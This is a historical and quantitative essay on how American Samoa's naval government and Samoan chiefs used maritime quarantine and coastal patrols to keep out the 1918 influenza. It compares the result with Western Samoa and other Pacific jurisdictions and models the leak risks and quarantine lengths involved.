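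The date affects how much credit the quarantine deserves for keeping influenza out during the following week. If a general order was already in force, vessels from Apia faced quarantine from the day the *Talune* arrived there. If the health officer had acted only against the *Sonoma*, influenza could have reached Pago Pago, on one of the small ships that ran between the colonies, before anyone there knew that Apia was infected.

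### Closing the route from Apia

By 14 November American Samoa had a limited quarantine against Western Samoa. Officials warned anyone leaving for Western Samoa that they would not be allowed back, and could not say how long the ban would last. Letters from Apia still came in after fumigation, and their writers were surprised that mass deaths had begun only a few days after the first mention of the disease.

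Poyer tightened the rules the following week. His radiogram to the American consul at Apia, with its five-day rule for ships and mail, arrived on 20 November according to the commission, but on 19 November according to the Press Association's *Samoan Epidemic Commission*, a newspaper report of the hearings. On 23 November, as the consul's reports grew worse, Poyer ordered a full quarantine of all vessels from Western Samoa. The order also banned travel to the western colony, explained the measures and asked people to remain calm. Droessler quotes its warning that "any disobedience of the order may result in the deaths of many people".

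Even under this order, a vessel from the west could enter Pago Pago if everyone aboard waited five days under guard. In practice, few people could travel in either direction. One resident of Apia who was in Pago Pago, where there was no influenza, needed several radiograms and a lot of help from the consul to get home.

Some people in Apia were also trying to keep ships away. *From Governor, American Samoa* (1918), a message recorded by the High Commission for Western Pacific Islands, reports that the *Dawn* reached Tutuila from Funafuti, in the Ellice Islands, on the 23rd. The ship sailed on to Apia but did not call there because of the epidemic. McLane writes that a party of Europeans rowed out to meet it outside the harbour, told the crew that they had buried 100 people in Apia that day, and asked them not to land. The governor expected the *Dawn* to leave Tutuila for Funafuti on 3 December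 with medical supplies and disinfectants, so it apparently returned to American Samoa afterwards. The Europeans had spent the day burying influenza victims and might well have been infectious, so they could have infected the crew if they came close.

The best-known test of the order came a few days after Poyer issued it. The regular mail steamer was in Pago Pago, and Colonel Logan, the administrator of Western Samoa, sent his own vessel there with a parcel of mail for San Francisco. Poyer went out to meet it and told its master, from two boat-lengths away, that if the vessel landed, the crew and mail would go into quarantine for five days. The master asked whether he could pass the mail directly to the steamer without landing. Poyer refused, because he was responsible for the steamer while it was in his harbour. The boat took the mail back to Apia, and Logan cut off radio contact soon afterwards.

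Poyer said he was astounded that the boat had come, and he had reason to be, since Logan had read the rule about mail in the radiogram. The parcel was probably not very dangerous, and the port had accepted fumigated letters from Apia less than two weeks before. But handing it over would have brought men from an infected island close to the steamer's crew, and an exception for the administrator's boat would have been hard to explain to Samoans who could not bring their relatives home.

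On 7 December Poyer asked Logan to stop all vessels from leaving Apia for Pago Pago until ten days after the last patient in Western Samoa had recovered. Poyer also extended the full quarantine to the other islands under the British High Commission for the Western Pacific, because they were infected too. McLane reports that at about the same time all of American Samoa's medical officers, nurses and corpsmen volunteered to help in the west but never received an answer. By then the Australian medical team had been at Apia for four days.

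### The beaches and the chiefs

A guard on Pago Pago harbour could stop steamers and trading vessels, but not Samoans in small boats, who could land on almost any beach. Poyer expected attempts by refugees from the epidemic and by American Samoans stranded on Upolu who wanted to get back to their families. One infected traveller who landed at night and walked to a village could have started an outbreak despite the quarantine at the port.

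The navy had too few Americans in the territory to watch the coast, so Samoans did it. They organised patrols around the whole colony with the support of the district chiefs Mauga, Satele and Tufele, who headed the traditional divisions of eastern Tutuila, western Tutuila and the Manu'a islands farther east. The patrols prevented landings and sent every boat they met to Pago Pago, where its passengers went into quarantine.

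It is unclear how much of this was Poyer's idea. Droessler writes that the order of 23 November enlisted chiefs and village leaders to patrol the coast of Tutuila. McLane gives the chiefs a larger part and emphasises that they were willing to build and staff the patrol system. Both accounts could be true, because an order from the governor would have achieved little in a distant village unless people there wanted to carry it out. They had strong reasons to, since the district chiefs were receiving official and private reports of the deaths across the water, and older Samoans remembered earlier epidemics that had come by ship.

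McLane concludes that without the chiefs, American Samoa would probably have had an epidemic like Western Samoa's. He doesn't say how many boats the patrols intercepted, so we don't know how many infected people they kept out. But his reasoning is sound, because the quarantine station at Pago Pago could not by itself control small boats travelling between the colonies. Terhune evidently agreed that the chiefs were important, because in June 1919 he recommended all three for presidential medals. Poyer received the Navy Cross.

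### What made the quarantine workable

The patrols could start quickly because the navy had left Samoan government largely in place. The first governor, Benjamin Tilley, divided the territory into fourteen counties that roughly followed the old high chieftainships. He appointed the county chiefs, but usually chose the man who already held the title by Samoan custom. Below them, heads of families selected 52 village chiefs, and the administration confirmed them. The police and local magistrates were Samoan too. So when Poyer wanted people to guard the coast, every village already had a recognised leader who could ask them.

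McLane argues that in the west, the Germans had weakened the chiefs by taking control of how titles were awarded, so New Zealand inherited leaders with too little authority to enforce a quarantine. This is plausible but hard to test, because Logan left the port open and the western chiefs never had a quarantine to enforce.

Trade was another difference, because nobody in Pago Pago stood to lose much from a quarantine. The town was the territory's only legal port for foreign ships, and little more than one overseas vessel a week came in. Traders did not need permanent premises there because the government, at the chiefs' request, auctioned the territory's main export, copra (dried coconut meat), once a year. Shipping companies based elsewhere did complain. During the smallpox quarantine of 1913, the Oceanic Steamship Company asked the governor to accept fumigation at the port of departure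 instead, and predicted "all-round hardship" if it could not carry cargo for Samoa. But a company that called once or twice a month had much less influence than Apia's resident planters and merchants.

Poyer also had almost unlimited authority. The United States had not extended its constitution or laws to the territory, and the governor commanded the inhabitants much as he did his sailors. The Navy Department had stopped reviewing the governor's regulations in 1902, although it could still amend them. In eighteen years nobody had overruled a quarantine declared at Pago Pago. Retro Report's short documentary on the two Samoas also treats the governor's freedom to act as a main cause of the success, along with the small population and the chiefs' help.

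Logan was also a military governor with little guidance, so Poyer's freedom to act does not explain why he used it. McLane describes this neglect from home as an advantage in Pago Pago, where officials learned to act alone, and as a handicap in Apia. The difference may be that Poyer's medical staff were naval officers who understood quarantine and worked with procedures their predecessors had used since 1901. The doctors at Apia had nothing similar. McLane acknowledges that much also depended on the individual governor.

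### Separate rules for Samoans

The quarantine did much less harm than an epidemic would have, but it disrupted schooling and separated families. Schools in American Samoa stopped for several months because many teachers from Tutuila were on Upolu when the route closed and could not get back. Some of the territory's children were at mission schools on Upolu and died there. Their families could not bring them home once the restrictions began, because a sick child could have carried influenza to Tutuila. A later governor claimed that freight and mail to the territory had continued without interruption, though McLane points out that he did not claim there were no delays.

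The rules also treated people differently by race. The procedure that Poyer described in 1917 already sent residents who arrived sick to either the 15-bed naval dispensary or the 120-bed Samoan Hospital, depending on their race. The influenza quarantine extended this distinction to healthy people. When a ship came out of quarantine without any infection aboard, white passengers who lived in Pago Pago could isolate themselves at home, while healthy Samoans from the same ship had to spend five days under observation in the hospital.

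By January 1919 ships from Apia could enter Pago Pago again, but only in daylight and without Samoan or part-Samoan crew. Their captains were asked to stay away if another ship was already in quarantine. Mail and non-Samoan passengers had to wait five days before coming ashore, and Samoans had to wait nine.

Samoans complained about the hospital rule, and Terhune responded in a speech in November 1919. He said that white residents came to the doctor twice a day voluntarily, but Samoans would "scatter all over the island" and the health officer could not examine them. He then suggested that they were ungrateful, saying, "Our methods have saved your lives from influenza". His concern about scattering had a practical basis, because most Samoans lived in villages that a doctor might visit once a year, and an infected person who went home to one could start an outbreak before anyone at the naval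 station heard of it. That could justify supervising people who lived far away, but the rule was based on race, not on where people lived.

The difference between five days for white passengers and nine for Samoans is even harder to defend. Influenza does not take longer to incubate in a Samoan than in a New Zealander. Officials feared that the disease would be especially deadly to Samoans, but a white passenger could infect them as easily as a Samoan passenger could. Either the port was taking a risk with every white passenger it released after five days, or it was holding Samoans four days longer than necessary.

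Anger over the epidemic led to a movement against the government in Western Samoa, but resentment of the quarantine rules did not do so in American Samoa. McLane cites a letter to Poyer from a man named Boteler, who had heard a ship's crew singing a Samoan version of "The Star-Spangled Banner" and asked the captain to translate it. The song contrasted the dead of Upolu with Tutuila, where "not a one is dead", and asked God to bless the American governor. A compliment that someone passed on to the governor is weak evidence of what most people thought, especially given the complaints Terhune had to answer. Still, McLane believes the quarantine helped keep American Samoa under the United States, and the contrast with Western Samoa makes that plausible.

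### How long it lasted

The quarantine became more elaborate after the epidemic in the west ended. Ships from San Francisco and Sydney had to bring a list of everyone's temperature at departure, and medical staff took temperatures again each day in port. Every ship went into monitored quarantine for five days, even if everyone aboard was healthy. Since most ships stayed in harbour for only a few hours, this probably meant that their crews never landed. Passengers for Pago Pago had a careful physical examination and then five days of isolation at home, with daily visits from medical staff. Those changing to smaller boats for Apia also had to wait five days.

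McLane dates these rules to the middle of 1920, but he cites the commission's report on its visit of 21 to 23 June 1919, so they were probably in force a year earlier. Isolation at home cannot have applied to all Samoans, because Terhune was still defending the hospital rule that November. The commission evidently liked the list of temperatures, since it recommended a similar register for every ship leaving New Zealand for the tropics.

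Accounts of when the quarantine ended differ by more than a year. Droessler says it lasted until mid-1920, while McLane says it continued, with changes, until late 1921. Officials relaxed the restrictions in stages, so the two may be dating the end of different measures. McLane's date fits better with the medical reports he cites, which describe the port after the pandemic. The navy turned the Goat Island quarantine station into housing for its own personnel, leaving the port without one. Most officers served in Samoa for only about two years, so those who had run the quarantine moved on. In 1921, 85 ships called at Tutuila, compared with 65 in 1913, and large new fuel tanks attracted still more from 1922.

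## Was it the quarantine that saved American Samoa?

If the two Samoas were alike in every way that affects an epidemic except the quarantine, then the quarantine must account for the difference in deaths. The comparison would be a natural experiment, in which events outside any researcher's control apply a measure to one group but not to another very similar one.

Influenza would have had very similar effects in the colonies once it came ashore, but they differed much more in how often it was likely to arrive.

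### One people and one climate

McLane finds no physical, dietary, religious, climatic or genetic difference that could have protected Samoans in the east but not in the west. Comparisons between other Pacific islands can rarely rule out all these differences. Tarantola, Horwood and colleagues, in *Host and viral genetic diversity can help explain mortality*, attribute some of the variation in death rates across the region to genetic differences, but Samoans on both sides of the border came from the same families.

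Immunity from earlier outbreaks is also an unlikely explanation. Mild influenza reached American Samoa in 1901 and 1913, but any resulting immunity would have made the 1918 disease rarer or milder rather than preventing it entirely. American Samoa had no recorded cases, even though most people in Western Samoa seem to have fallen ill, so the simplest explanation is that the virus never got ashore.

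Distance alone probably did not keep influenza away from American Samoa. The *Talune* did not call at Savai'i, which had only 14,223 people, but influenza crossed from Upolu anyway, within four days by Field's account, and killed 19 percent of them. American Samoa was farther from Upolu and under another government, but Samoan boats could reach it. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) reports that western Samoans used ocean-going canoes to seek shelter there. Without any controls, someone infectious would very likely have landed on Tutuila during the epidemic.

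### Fewer ships and a different government

In the partition of 1899, the Americans took Tutuila for its harbour, and the naval colony there had little trade and a governor who was free to close the port. So American Samoa was less exposed to influenza than Western Samoa and could also impose a quarantine more easily. With only two colonies to compare, nobody can fully separate the effects of the quarantine from those of light shipping traffic. People also remember this pair because the contrast is so extreme. They would have paid less attention to a quarantined island that caught influenza anyway, or to an open one that escaped it by chance.

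In ordinary years Pago Pago received only a third as many foreign ships as Apia. Traffic may have been even lighter in 1918, because few ships were available in the Pacific at the end of the war, according to *Pacific island societies destabilised by infectious diseases*. The *Talune* did not call at Pago Pago, and half of the regular mail steamers came from Australia, where the pandemic did not appear until January 1919. So in the last weeks of 1918, only about one mail steamer a month arrived from the infected side of the Pacific.

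The *Sonoma* was one of these, but it is not strong evidence that the quarantine worked, because it may no longer have been infectious when it reached Pago Pago. The only two people still sick there had pneumonia, which the Samoan Epidemic Commission called an after-effect of influenza. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* explains that long voyages made quarantine easier for islands because the infection had often died out before a ship reached port.

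The strength of the evidence that the quarantine worked depends on how many infected vessels came. Let *p* be the leak probability, the chance that an infected arrival passes the infection through the quarantine. If *n* infected vessels arrive and each has the same chance, the community escapes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A quarantine that leaked half the time would have had an even chance of stopping a single ship like the *Sonoma*, but less than one chance in a thousand of stopping ten. American Samoa's escape is therefore strong evidence if the patrols and port guards dealt with many infected boats, but weak evidence if the *Sonoma* was the only infected vessel that came. Without a count of the infected boats, it is hard to say which.

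Luck may have mattered most in the week after the *Talune* reached Apia. It is uncertain whether Poyer had already closed the port in October. If he had not, American Samoa may have escaped that week only because nobody infectious happened to cross.

### The measles of 1911

Seven years earlier, the naval station at Pago Pago had tried to keep out measles and failed. After cases appeared in Tonga in November 1910, the *Dawn*, a German vessel based in Western Samoa, brought a case to Apia. Officials there quarantined the ship, but it sailed to Pago Pago before the quarantine was over, and the naval station quarantined it again. Meanwhile the monthly freight ship from Auckland brought measles back to Apia. Once the *Dawn* resumed carrying passengers between Upolu and Tutuila, the disease quickly spread to Pago Pago. The station imposed another strict quarantine, but it did not help. Measles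 killed 24 of every 1,000 people on Tutuila and 27 of every 1,000 in the Manu'a group.

An imported epidemic could evidently take hold in American Samoa despite its small size and remoteness. The measles outbreak also shows how dangerous the route from Apia was, because the infection came through Western Samoa and not directly from overseas. In 1918 Poyer restricted that route throughout the worst of the epidemic, and the chiefs' patrols watched the beaches. Influenza was also easier to stop than measles, which spreads more readily and can leave an infected person seeming well for ten days or more. A five-day wait that suited influenza would have released many people who were about to fall ill with measles.

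The station's record before 1918 was mixed. Its quarantine had stopped measles in 1908, but in early 1913 a mild influenza came in on a ship nobody could identify, even though the health officer was inspecting every incoming vessel. Few people in October 1918 could therefore have expected the port to go the next three years without an influenza death.

### Eleven jurisdictions compared

Comparing two colonies cannot show how often quarantine works. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) looked for evidence from the whole region in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. They searched four medical and scientific databases and the national archives in Wellington and Canberra, and obtained material from government departments, the Secretariat of the Pacific Community and WHO. They counted any country, territory or state that could set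 its own border controls as a jurisdiction, so Tasmania was separate from mainland Australia. They found 35 articles and documents on border control, covering 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions, and reviewed another 21 archival documents.

McLeod and colleagues defined strict quarantine as monitoring all passengers and crew for at least one day before anyone could disembark. One day is a low threshold, but the four jurisdictions that met it all required five or seven. Under partial quarantine, officials routinely released passengers who had no symptoms. McLeod and colleagues also collected the death rates below, except for Tonga's.

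| Jurisdiction | Quarantine | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tonga | None | 40 to 80 (McLane) |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
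| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

McLeod and colleagues, citing a 1995 chapter by Phyllis Herda, give Tonga's death rate as 840 per 1,000, or 84 percent of the population. That number cannot be right. McLane estimates 4 to 8 percent, and *Influenza Scourge*, a newspaper report from December 1918, put the loss at about 10 percent. The intended figure may have been 84 per 1,000, which falls between those two estimates, but this is a guess. Even a loss of 4 percent would have been a disaster. Tonga's only doctor had left for Fiji a few days before the outbreak, and help did not arrive until 5 December.

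All four strict quarantines delayed influenza, though by very different lengths of time:

- Mainland Australia began its quarantine in October 1918 and had its first cases in early January 1919, three months after New Zealand.
- Tasmania closed itself off on 27 January 1919, once New South Wales had reported cases, and kept influenza out until August.
- New Caledonia relied on Australia to hold ships before they left Australian ports. Influenza arrived in July 1921, on ships from Sydney and Wallis Island.
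- American Samoa had no influenza until 1920, according to McLeod and colleagues, and no recorded deaths from it then. McLane doubts that anyone can know whether the 1920 illness was the pandemic virus.

Partial quarantine failed in Fiji and Tahiti, and influenza reached them at about the same time as it reached the jurisdictions without border controls. Tahiti's death rate was almost as high as Western Samoa's. Shanks and Brundage put the death rate in French Polynesia, the colony that included Tahiti, at 16 percent.

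Fiji is a less straightforward test of partial quarantine than Tahiti appears to be. The British Ministry of Health's *Report on the Pandemic of Influenza, 1918-19* (1920) summarises the views of Fiji's Chief Medical Officer, who thought it uncertain, or even impossible to establish, how the epidemic had entered. He said that influenza, some of it severe, had been present in scattered districts for months, and that every ship had arrived with a clean bill of health until the disease was raging throughout the colony. If the virus was already there, restrictions on passengers could not have kept it out.

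But the *Talune* had brought influenza to Suva on 4 November despite its clean bill of health. The main epidemic began in the middle of the month, and the first deaths in Suva came on the 17th. This timing fits infection during the ship's first visit. *Influenza Scourge* blames the ship's return on 16 November, which was too late to explain deaths the next day. McLane adds that Fiji's medical staff had been warned but discounted the risk, and were under strong economic pressure not to quarantine ships.

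### How much the comparison proves

The dates when influenza arrived are stronger evidence that quarantine worked than the death rates are. According to McLeod and colleagues, the four jurisdictions with strict quarantine escaped the first months of the epidemic and the other seven did not. If quarantine made no difference and four of the eleven places escaped at random, the chance that they would be exactly those four is 1 in 330. This overstates the evidence because the cases are not independent. Australia ran the quarantine that protected New Caledonia, and its barrier against overseas ships also protected Tasmania before January 1919. Counting Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia as one case leaves two successes among nine places and raises the chance to 1 in 36.

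McLeod and colleagues found no information on border control for fourteen jurisdictions, some of which may have had strict quarantines that failed. Local health officials in all four successful places credited quarantine, but they had an interest in doing so.

The death rates reflect much more than border policy. New Zealand had no systematic border control and lost 7.4 people per 1,000, while Fiji had partial quarantine and a death rate seven times as high. McLeod and colleagues acknowledge that earlier immunity, poverty, crowding and the share of people living in the countryside may all have affected the results, but they could not test any of these with the surviving data. They also consider whether the virus became milder over time, so that places infected later suffered less. Tasmania's chief health officer described the disease there as milder than on the mainland, but McLeod and colleagues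 found little good evidence for this explanation or any other.

J. H. L. Cumpston, who directed Australia's quarantine service, insisted that the quarantine had never leaked. The Dominion's *Quarantine Barriers* (1919) summarises his argument that nobody had traced an outbreak on land to a quarantined ship, and that four weeks had passed between the last infected arrival and the first reported case ashore. He thought the Australian epidemic had developed from an influenza already in the country in July and August 1918. If he was right, Australia kept the overseas virus out completely, and its low death rate came from a different strain and is not evidence about the value of delay. But Cumpston was defending his own service, which he claimed had given Australia "absolute immunity", according to Labour History Canberra's *The ‘Spanish’ Influenza Pandemic in Australia, 1912-19*. A few unreported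 mild cases could easily have carried the virus through those four weeks, so his evidence does not rule out a leak.

McLeod and colleagues think it unlikely that remoteness and a lack of ships explain the successes, because so few places in the Pacific escaped. The only area they could identify with no reported influenza from 1918 to 1922 was the Lau and Yasawa islands in Fiji. Shanks and Brundage think escape was less rare, at least in 1918 and 1919. They believe extreme isolation probably protected the New Hebrides, the Solomon Islands and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands.

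Cumpston had credited Australia's quarantine with protecting the same islands. In the comparison that the Ministry of Health reprinted, the islands that depended on New Zealand for supplies had severe epidemics, and those that traded only with Australia escaped. He put "the Samoan Islands" in the first group, overlooking American Samoa. Having few ships and trading with a port free of influenza may both have protected these remote islands. American Samoa also benefited from its link to Australia, because ships from Sydney posed little danger until January. But it could not rely on isolation, because there was an epidemic less than 50 km away and people were trying to escape it by boat.

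### How many lives did it save?

The 1920 census counted 8,058 people in American Samoa. At Western Samoa's death rate of 19.6 to 22 percent, influenza would have killed roughly 1,600 to 1,800 of them.

This estimate assumes that influenza would certainly have reached American Samoa if nobody had tried to stop it. That seems close to the truth, given how quickly it reached Savai'i, and a 90 percent chance of arrival would lower expected deaths by only a tenth. The estimate also assumes that an epidemic there would have been as deadly as the one in Western Samoa, which is less certain. At Tonga's death rate of 4 to 8 percent, American Samoa would have lost about 320 to 650 people.

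Western Samoa is a better guide than Tonga because its people were so similar to American Samoa's, but some differences might have lowered the death rate in American Samoa if influenza had arrived. The naval station had three doctors and almost thirty trained assistants for 8,000 people. The chiefs who organised the patrols could perhaps have organised food and water too, though they and the medical staff might also have fallen ill. American Samoa may also have had proportionately more children, who died much less often than adults in Western Samoa. Its population grew by 41 percent between 1900 and 1920, compared with 17 percent in Western Samoa between 1902 and 1918. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the quarantine saved between several hundred and about 1,800 lives, and more than 1,000 seems more likely than fewer. Influenza did reach the territory later, but that epidemic was much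 milder, so its deaths hardly change the estimate.

The case that the quarantine saved American Samoa is strongest from mid-November onwards. By then officials were enforcing it against an island where the virus was almost everywhere, and the measles outbreak had already shown that an epidemic could cross from there. Without the quarantine, it is very unlikely that weeks would have passed with no infectious person landing at an open port or on an unguarded beach. For the first week after the *Talune* arrived, and for the few ships from San Francisco, light traffic and luck could explain the escape almost as well as the quarantine does. McLane gives the quarantine most of the credit, but he also thinks that a single missed landing on a secluded beach would have undone it.

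## How strict must a quarantine be, and for how long?

A quarantine has to stop every infected ship, so even a small chance of a leak per ship becomes dangerous if enough of them arrive. A short formula shows how small that chance must be.

### The chance of escape

The leak probability *p* applies only to infected ships, and many arrivals may be healthy. If a fraction *q* of ships carry the infection, the chance that any one arrival lets it ashore is *qp*. If what happens with one ship has no effect on the next, a community that receives *n* ships escapes with probability

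(1 − *qp*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*nqp*) when *qp* is small,

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The product *nqp* is the number of leaks to expect over the whole period. One expected leak leaves a 37 percent chance of escape. For a 90 percent chance, the expected number has to be about a tenth of a leak.

McLane counts 65 overseas ships at Pago Pago in 1913. At that rate, about 108 would have arrived during the quarantine if it lasted 20 months, from November 1918 to mid-1920. Mid-1920 is the earlier of the two dates historians give for its end. For the island to have a 90 percent chance of escaping infection, *qp* had to be below about 0.001. If one ship in ten was infected, the leak probability had to be below about 1 percent. A leak probability of 5 percent would have reduced the chance of escaping infection to 58 percent, and one of 10 percent would have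 reduced it to 34 percent.

The traffic figure comes from prewar records, and the other inputs are illustrative. Most of the danger came in the first few months, because fewer ships would have carried influenza as the pandemic faded. The formula can allow for this by adding up *qp* ship by ship.

Small boats landing on beaches were a second route for infection, and each added route lowers an island's chance of escaping. Suppose that 50 boats from Upolu tried to reach Tutuila during the epidemic and half of them carried influenza. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping every infection by this route, the chiefs' patrols could miss only about one infected boat in 500. If the port had a 90 percent chance of keeping influenza out, the whole island's chance of escaping would be about 86 percent. Nobody knows how many boats came, but so soon after the outbreak on Upolu, the beaches may well have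 been harder to protect than the harbour.

Australia's records give a rough check on these numbers. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* reports that Australia quarantined 79 infected and 149 uninfected ships between October 1918 and May 1919. About a third were infected, compared with the one in ten assumed for Pago Pago. Officials found no direct evidence that infection had escaped from any of the ships.

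Even if nothing did escape, 79 infected ships are too few to establish a leak probability as low as 1 percent. A quarantine with a leak probability of nearly 4 percent per infected ship would still have a one in twenty chance of stopping all 79. At 1 percent per ship, at least one leak was slightly more likely than not. A port service good enough to give Pago Pago a 90 percent chance of keeping influenza out could easily have failed in Australia, because so many more infected ships arrived there.

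Some leaks may also have gone unnoticed. The same review cites reports that ships' officers and returning soldiers hid illness to avoid a long quarantine. At Sydney's quarantine hospital, two nurses caught influenza from their patients, although health officials found no sign that anyone leaving the station had spread it.

### When to start counting

A fixed wait like the five days at Pago Pago can fail because people in quarantine infect each other. A passenger who falls ill on the second day might infect a cabin-mate on the fourth, who still feels well when the quarantine ends on the fifth and then falls ill ashore. A longer fixed period helps only if the chain of infections ends before the quarantine does, and in a large group it may not.

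When a ship had influenza aboard, Australia counted the quarantine period from the most recent case, so each new patient restarted the count. It held ships without cases for a fixed period, which *Public Health in a Federation* gives as seven days for ships that had been in contact with South African or New Zealand ports. If a ship went on to another Australian port, it sailed in quarantine and those still aboard went through the same measures again.

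Counting the quarantine period from the last case works well for influenza because successive patients usually fall ill only two to four days apart. A chain of infection would normally stay hidden through a week without new cases only if about two infections in a row went unnoticed. The disadvantage is that nobody can say in advance when the quarantine will end. The troopship *Medic* was in quarantine at Sydney for almost a month, according to Bar News' *Reflections on the Influenza Pandemic of 1919*.

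The rule also depends on recognising the last case. Australian officials took temperatures daily and isolated anyone at 99°F (37.2°C) or above. Because doctors could easily mistake mild influenza for something else, the law covered "any febrile, toxic, septicaemic conditions similar to influenza". Cases were still missed. Bar News describes a man named MacAllister, who arrived at Newcastle, New South Wales, on a steamer from Melbourne in February 1919. The ship's surgeon and the local health officer, neither of whom had seen this form of influenza, diagnosed typhoid and sent him to an ordinary hospital ward, where five nurses, six patients, two wardsmen and a doctor caught influenza. The disease was already present in New South Wales and Victoria by then, but the same mistake in October 1918 could have started the Australian epidemic.

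Other authorities started counting at different points:

- New South Wales made ships from Victoria and South Australia anchor offshore until four days after leaving their last port, according to the Royal Australian Historical Society's *Flu Pandemic proclamation timeline* (2023). A ship that had spent three of those days at sea had to wait only one more.
- Regulations that the Commonwealth of Australia (1919) issued in January required some travellers to declare that they had not been in contact with a case of influenza for seven days.
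- Directions to ships' masters in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* told them to isolate each patient for as long as the fever lasted and one week after.

Counting the quarantine period from a traveller's last contact with the disease makes the most medical sense, but people often do not know that they have met someone infectious. A long enough voyage can replace time in quarantine, but passengers on a short steamer trip could still be infecting each other when they arrived.

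### Outbreaks in quarantine

Australia's quarantine service concluded that "neither inhalation, inoculation, nor isolation of the sick would stop an epidemic", although it thought the measures had probably reduced the number of cases. On three ships, staff had checked temperatures daily and removed the sick, but 30, 46 and 89 percent of the people aboard still fell ill. The London directions, in contrast, told masters that isolating the first patient immediately would prevent an epidemic aboard.

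Alahakoon and colleagues tried to measure that reduction. Of the 79 infected ships from overseas, only four had detailed enough records to model. The researchers simulated how people on each ship caught influenza, became infectious and recovered, with separate transmission rates within and between crew and passengers. They ran the simulation many times and kept the runs that resembled the ship's records. Because some records were sparse, they assumed that the transmission rates on the four ships were related, so that each ship's data could improve the estimates for the others.

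Two of the ships, the *Medic* and the *Boonah*, had records of people moving to a quarantine station. For these ships, the researchers compared each simulated outbreak with a matching one in which everybody stayed aboard. On the *Medic*, taking people off prevented a median of 18 infections, or about 7 percent, with the middle half of the estimates between 5 and 31. On the *Boonah*, it prevented about one infection, because the outbreak had already passed its peak when the ship reached Fremantle.

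The stations could still have protected Australia despite these small benefits, because Alahakoon and colleagues counted only infections aboard. They left out people who fell ill after moving to the station and any spread to the public. Their results suggest that once an outbreak was well under way, a station could protect people ashore much more than those on the ship.

They also found that on the three troopships, influenza spread at least three times as readily among the crew or among the passengers as between the two groups. The estimates are very uncertain, but they support dividing people in quarantine into small groups that do not mix. Each chain of infection could then reach fewer people, and one new case would not have to restart the quarantine period for the whole ship.

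### Is nine days enough?

If each traveller stays completely apart from the others, a fixed quarantine period makes sense again. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* (Nishiura, Wilson and Baker, 2009) calculates how long it should be. The paper assumes that every infected traveller caught influenza at the moment of arrival, that staff spot and isolate anyone who develops symptoms, and that nobody infects anyone else in quarantine.

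A traveller is dangerous on release only if still infectious and not yet visibly ill. The chance of this after *t* days simplifies to

(1 − *G*(*t*)) × (1 − *αF*(*t*)).

Here *G*(*t*) is the share of a patient's onward infections that would normally have happened by day *t*, so the first bracket is the infectiousness that remains. *F*(*t*) is the chance that someone who will develop symptoms has done so by day *t*, and *α* is the share of infected people who ever develop them, which Nishiura and colleagues took to be two-thirds. The other third never look ill, so quarantine has to outlast their infectious period as well as the incubation period.

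Using data from seasonal influenza, Nishiura and colleagues estimated that 4.7 days of quarantine would prevent 95 percent of infected travellers from being infectious on release, and 8.6 days would prevent 99 percent. An estimate based only on the incubation period would have been less than three days for 95 percent. They recommended nine days, or six if officials also used a rapid test that detected 69 percent of infections.

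They then simulated 8,000 arrivals, 800 of them infected. After 4.8 days of quarantine, a median of 39 people were still infectious when they left, but together they infected only five others because most were near the end of their illness. After 8.7 days, eight were still infectious and typically infected nobody.

The same formula gives an effectiveness of about 96 percent for Pago Pago's five days, 98 percent for Australia's seven and 99 percent for nine. If the model is roughly right, the nine days that Pago Pago required of Samoans in January 1919 would have been a reasonable precaution for white passengers too. But the extra risk of releasing people after five days depends on how many infections caused no symptoms. Nishiura and colleagues mention a historical estimate that only 9 percent did, which would raise the effectiveness of five days to almost 99 percent.

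The assumption that nobody spreads influenza in quarantine matters more. It might hold for people in single hotel rooms, but not on a troopship or for parents with small children. Nishiura and colleagues left transmission within quarantine to future research. Until someone works that out, nine days is a reasonable rule for people who are kept apart, while a group living together needs a count that restarts with each new case.

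### Reducing the number of arrivals

An island can also lower its risk of an outbreak by admitting fewer people. Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues (2009), in *Small islands and pandemic influenza*, estimated how much this would help 17 Pacific countries and territories without quarantine or screening. They calculated the chance that no arriving traveller would start a major outbreak during a pandemic lasting up to a year, using three values of R0, the measure of how readily the virus spreads.

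| R0 | Most travellers for a 50% chance of escape | American Samoa's chance after a 99% cut in travel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 380 | 27% |
| 2.25 | 155 | 4% |
| 3.0 | 115 | 1% |

American Samoa had 72,800 arrivals in 2006, so a 99 percent cut would still have left 728. Even at the lowest R0, such a cut gave only six of the 17 places a better than even chance of escape. Tuvalu, with 1,130 arrivals a year, had the best chance, at least 93 percent at every R0.

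These results follow the same exponential curve as the formula for ships, with travellers in place of ships, and the curve also gives the limits for a safer target. For a 90 percent chance of escape, an island without quarantine could admit only about 58 travellers during the whole pandemic at the lowest R0, and about 17 at the highest.

Sending away people who look ill would help only a little. Eichner and colleagues estimated that nearly 75 percent of infected travellers would have no symptoms on arrival. In their model, at the lowest R0 and with travel already cut by 99 percent, stopping all infected travellers with symptoms from infecting anyone raised Tonga's chance of escape from 32 to 46 percent. Partial quarantine let most infected passengers land, which helps to explain why it failed in Fiji and Tahiti in 1918.

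Cutting travel and quarantining everyone who still comes work much better together. If quarantine removed 95 percent of the risk from each of American Samoa's 728 travellers, its chance of escape under the exponential curve would rise from 27 percent to about 94 percent for the lowest R0, and from 1 percent to about 80 percent for the highest. This estimate roughly combines two models and assumes that nobody avoids the border controls. American Samoa had a similar combination of light traffic and quarantine in 1918.

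### More than one refuge

Refuges that are each likely to fail can still give a good chance that some community survives uninfected. If each of *k* refuges escapes with probability *E*, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − *E*)ᵏ.

If each refuge has a 10 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 88 percent with twenty refuges and 99 percent with forty-four.

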